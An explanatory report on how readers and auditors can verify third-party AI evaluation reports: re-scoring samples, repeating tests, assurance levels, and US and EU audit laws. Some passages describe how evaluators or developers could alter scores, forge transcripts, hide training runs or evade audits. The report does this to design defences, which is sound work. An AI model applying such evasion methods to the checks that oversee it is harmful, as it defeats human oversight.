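1. Compare the report with the dated test plan. Recalculate the plan's hash, then look for any item, scoring rule or comparison in the plan that has no counterpart in the report.
2. Match the model identifiers in the plan, the report, the evaluator's logs and the product on sale.
3. Ask for the amendment log and the log of the developer's comments, and look up every difference found so far.
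4. Re-score a random sample of the transcripts.
5. Pay a second evaluator to repeat part of the test.

Suppose the plan for the invented refusal test lists 500 requests, but the report gives a refusal rate of 97.2% on 460. A reader can spot the missing 40 in minutes. The evaluator's reason in the amendment log might be that they were atypical, which sounds reasonable, but the comment log might show that the developer had asked the evaluator to leave them out a week earlier.

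If there was no plan, the reader can still do the other checks but has to treat the choice of method as unverified.

The evaluator or the developer may refuse to hand over the logs. When a company denies access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Readers can do the same, but should first ask whether a contract stops the evaluator from sharing the logs, because in that case the refusal is evidence about the developer more than about the evaluator.

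### Re-scoring a random sample

Re-scoring a long test in full can take weeks, but a small sample will usually expose widespread tampering. Suppose someone has altered the scores of 50 out of 1,000 items, or 5%. The chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one of them is about

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The exact figure is nearer 96%, because the checker never draws the same item twice. Test length makes little difference, so a sample of 60 would work almost as well on 100,000 items if 5% of them were wrong.

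A checker who finds nothing wrong in 60 items can be fairly confident that the altered share is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. If someone had altered only 10 of the 1,000 scores, a sample of 60 would miss all of them more than half the time. The checker would need to check about 260 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

When a result is close, altering a few scores is enough to change it. The model in the refusal test needed 475 refusals to pass. If it really refused 474 requests, an evaluator could turn four failures into refusals and report 478. A random sample of 60 from the 500 would include at least one of those four only about 40% of the time. The checker can improve the odds by also re-scoring every reply that looks ambiguous, perhaps using a language model to find them. The random sample is still necessary, because a dishonest evaluator can guess which replies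 will look suspicious and alter others.

A different score doesn't prove tampering. The two graders in the earlier example disagreed on 4% of replies, so a checker who re-scores 60 should expect two or three honest disagreements. The direction of the disagreements can reveal more than their number. If two equally strict graders disagree on seven scores, all seven of the original scores will favour the developer less than 1% of the time. That pattern may only mean that the original grader was more lenient, so a checker who finds it should look at the saved scoring records to see whether anyone edited them.

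The checker has to draw the sample, and should wait until the evaluator has hashed the complete set of transcripts and scores. Otherwise, the evaluator could edit the 60 sampled transcripts before sending them. If a transcript is missing, the checker should report that rather than just draw another. Re-scoring can't expose a forged transcript, since the score will match the forged text. To catch forgery, the checker can ask the company hosting the model for its record of the requests, if it kept one, or run the requests again.

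### Repeating part of the test

A second evaluator can send the original requests to the same version of the model, using the same harness. Most scores should match, and a large difference suggests a faulty record or a change in the model or setup. The evaluator can also write new requests of the same kind, which may show that the model's exposure to the original ones had inflated its score. If the budget allows only one of these checks, the evaluator should choose the one that tests for the more likely problem.

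The first evaluator shouldn't know in advance which part the second will repeat, because they could then be careful with only that part. For the same reason, the back-checkers in Gujarat randomly chose which of the auditors' readings to repeat.

An evaluation can be repeated only if the developer keeps the tested version available and the evaluator documents the work well enough for someone else to follow. Brundage and colleagues want another auditor with the same access to be able to reproduce the key steps. They also suggest measuring how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If auditors often disagree, readers should put less weight on any single report, even a well-documented one.

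### What an assurance level tells a reader

Most readers can't do all five checks, so they need to know how much the auditor has already verified. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | What a reader can conclude | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Standard tests and a review of documents found no glaring problem in one system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
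| AAL-2, moderate | Months | In the areas the auditor sampled, the company did what it claimed | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The findings about the company as a whole are very likely true | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The findings hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in cryptography |

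At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without verifying it. The findings can be correct but still misleading because of what the paper calls portfolio blindness. For example, an auditor may show that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier version runs inside the company or on a customer's servers.

AAL-2 is the lowest level that covers much of what this report calls process integrity. At this level, the auditor reproduces some of the company's tests, checks that the audited model matches the one in use, and can catch a company that published only its favourable results. The auditor also sees part of the training data, so they could search that part for test questions. The auditor sees all the training data only at AAL-3.

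Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. They were unsure when AAL-3 and AAL-4 would be, but thought 2027 was possible if serious investment began soon. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has some features of the higher levels, such as continuing access to internal tools. But it can't see the details of the models' architecture, and AAL-3 requires full access to the inner workings of every model.

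Readers shouldn't rely on the label alone. An audit that lasted three weeks and used only an API isn't AAL-2, even if that label is on its cover page.

Verification that could withstand deliberate deception would need AAL-4. The main difficulty is knowing whether the company has shown the auditor everything. It could switch off a safety feature after an inspection, or somebody could carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Auditors would therefore need logs that reveal tampering, and a full account of the company's computing power, detailed enough to reveal even fairly small hidden training runs. They would use hardware attestation and take some chips apart to check that nobody had modified them. Several teams, chosen separately and sharing no tools or suppliers, would make unannounced inspections. Other specialists would try to defeat the verification system.

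Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. An insurer deciding whether to cover a customer-service chatbot could hardly justify the expense. Even AAL-3 assumes that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent, which an audit of the developer can't establish.

### What the law requires of evaluators

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits of developers. Charnock and colleagues report that its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance with the relevant section of the law. The audits begin in 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer. The same section requires the developer to publish a framework that covers how it manages catastrophic risks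 and uses outside assessors. A developer whose framework doesn't mention contamination or changes of method could probably pass the audit despite handling both badly.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) binds only companies that sign it. In its safety chapter, signatories promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues) test models that could pose systemic risks, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. For each model the chapter covers, the company also sends the EU's AI Office a report that describes how it ran and scored the tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If someone had altered 5% of the items, five samples would include an altered one only about 23%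 of the time, but the Office can ask for more samples.

California regulates who may conduct an audit, but its two new laws don't require anyone to be audited. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may conduct the audits it covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must turn down an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also can't seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit.

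Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) adds that auditors can't assess their own earlier work and must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The record-keeping rule may be the most useful for checking a report, because nobody can re-score deleted transcripts. The auditor must give the report to the audited company, but neither account mentions a duty to publish it.

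The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organisations. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), forbids payment that depends on the result. But it lets these organisations take payment from the company under assessment and doesn't stop that company from choosing among them, so opinion shopping remains possible. The organisations must list their proposed benchmarks and methods when they apply, and report any changes once a year. A reader of these reports could learn that an evaluator had switched benchmarks, but not that it had rewritten a scoring rule halfway through an audit.

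Many evaluations will fall outside both laws. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the laws cover only audits of controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. If a developer voluntarily hires someone to test whether its model helps with serious crimes, that test may not qualify. The laws probably cover the independent child-safety audits that a third Californian law requires of companion chatbot operators, described in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

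SB 813 gave the state until 2028 to publish its criteria for verification organisations. On 18 September, Newsom brought the deadline forward to 1 May 2027 and ordered the state to open the register of auditors the same year. According to Mondaq, he also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organisations inside frontier developers and having them check the developers' risk assessments.

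New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues leave it out of their October 2026 table of American laws on independent verification, so it will probably do little to help readers check an evaluator's independence, test material or methods.

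The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord isn't legally enforceable. Kalkar and colleagues think this kind of self-regulation could devalue independent verification.

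| Rule | Takes effect | Evaluator independence | Contamination | Changes in method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2025, for signatories | Independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | General duty of rigour | Company describes its methods to the AI Office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Auditors must be financially independent | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by May 2027 | Detailed criteria, but the company can choose and pay | No specific rule | Evaluator reports changes once a year |
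| California AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from 2029 | Detailed rules on ties | No specific rule | Auditor describes the audit's limitations |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Promise of an external auditor | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Readers who rely on these rules will learn much more about an evaluator's finances than about the test questions. Congress could change the requirements. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed by a licensed organisation every six months, and a discussion draft from June would override some state laws on AI governance.

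### Inspecting the inspectors

A licence shows that an evaluator met certain conditions when it applied, but someone still has to check its later work. In American financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this. Congress created it after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. It sets standards, inspects selected audits and can punish auditors who break the rules.

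Some evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits comes from countries that refused to admit its inspectors. Auditors there could still audit companies listed in the United States, so researchers could compare them with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

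These are indirect measures of quality, and countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits. But the results fit those from Gujarat, and both suggest that auditors do more honest or careful work when someone might check it.

Kalkar and colleagues propose reviews for AI evaluators that would each end in one of three decisions: accept the work, accept it with corrections, or declare it materially deficient. An evaluator whose evidence didn't support its conclusions would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would also pause its new assignments.

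Inspectors usually learn most from high-stakes evaluations and those that drew complaints, but these are a poor guide to the typical evaluation. If inspectors find serious faults in 12 of 30 suspicious reports, it doesn't follow that 40% of all reports have serious faults. The oversight body should therefore publish the results of its random inspections separately.

Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor redo an audit with the same access. This would reveal more than reading the files, since neat files can describe work that the evaluator did badly or not at all. They would also give people from outside the AI and audit industries significant representation on the oversight body's board, and let several governments appoint and remove board members, to make it harder for one government, AI companies or audit firms to capture the body. The few people who know enough to inspect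 an AI evaluation may still have worked with the evaluators they inspect.

### Insiders and uninvited testers

Some failures don't show up in any document an outsider is likely to see. If a team trained a model on the test questions and deleted the files, outsiders may have the best chance of finding out from an employee who was there.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires certain developers to protect whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An employee who reports that test questions leaked may not be sure the leak counts as a serious risk. That is easier to argue if the test measured dangerous abilities than if it measured basic arithmetic. Under AB 1405, a registered auditor can't stop its own staff from whistleblowing or retaliate against them for it. CalMatters notes that members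 of the public will also be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the register.

At the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues propose bounties for whistleblowers who reveal theft or computing power that the company hasn't accounted for. A bounty could help someone who expects to lose their job, but it could also attract false reports. Paying only after investigators confirm the claim would reduce that problem, but the whistleblower might then wait a long time for the money.

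Outsiders who test a model without permission face different risks. Suppose a researcher checks the refusal test against the product on sale by sending the 500 requests through an ordinary account. To the developer, this looks like someone seeking help with 500 serious crimes. The developer could close the account or threaten legal action under its terms of service. A researcher who fears this may decide not to run the test, or to keep quiet about the result.

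A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow certain rules won't be punished for their testing. Brundage and colleagues want one that protects researchers from both lawsuits and account closures. Researchers would have to test in good faith under published rules, disclose problems responsibly, and avoid taking or misusing sensitive data. In a dispute, they would have to show they had met these conditions, so a criminal couldn't avoid punishment just by claiming to be a researcher. Developers could offer much of this protection without a new law by publishing what testing they allow and promising not to retaliate.

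Invited auditors may need protection too. A small firm could be sued for far more than its fee if an honest report caused a developer's share price to fall, so it might refuse to audit the riskiest systems. The June discussion draft in Congress would make licensed verification organisations immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would reassure them but might also protect careless ones. Brundage and colleagues warn against a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm within the scope of the audit.

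### Does this reward good paperwork?

A regime built on plans, logs and licences may favour evaluators who are good at producing documents. An evaluator could write a plan so vague that nothing it did would count as a departure, then truthfully report no amendments. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation could become a business of streamlined checklists with little science. Brundage and colleagues point out that people who have to meet a measurable target tend to work towards the measure and neglect its purpose. They add that official standards often take years to update, while AI can change within months.

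The legal benefits of an audit could make this worse. Under SB 813, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model. A developer might therefore buy the cheapest audit a court will take seriously. Brundage and colleagues think giving companies a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

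Satisfying several regimes at once is also a burden. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's laws partly because they would add to the fragmentation of AI rules. OpenAI supported the laws but also called for mandatory national requirements. To limit duplication, SB 813 directs the state to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. This saves work, but a weak audit could then satisfy more than one regulator.

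Requiring fewer documents wouldn't solve the problem, because flexible standards make opinion shopping easier and leave checkers with nothing to compare a report against. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change as the technology does. It would also help if inspectors spent less time confirming that a log exists and more time re-scoring transcripts and repeating tests. An evaluator who does poor work can still fill in every field of a template, but will find it harder to produce scores that a second team can reproduce.

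Kalkar and colleagues borrow another idea from forensic laboratories, which is to slip simulated cases into an evaluator's ordinary work. An overseer could commission an evaluation of a model that it had secretly trained on some of the public test questions, or swap the checkpoint halfway through, and see whether the evaluator noticed and reported the problem. This would be hard to arrange with a commercial model because the developer would have to help and might warn an evaluator it liked. The overseer could avoid involving the developer by running an open-weight model on its own servers under an invented name.
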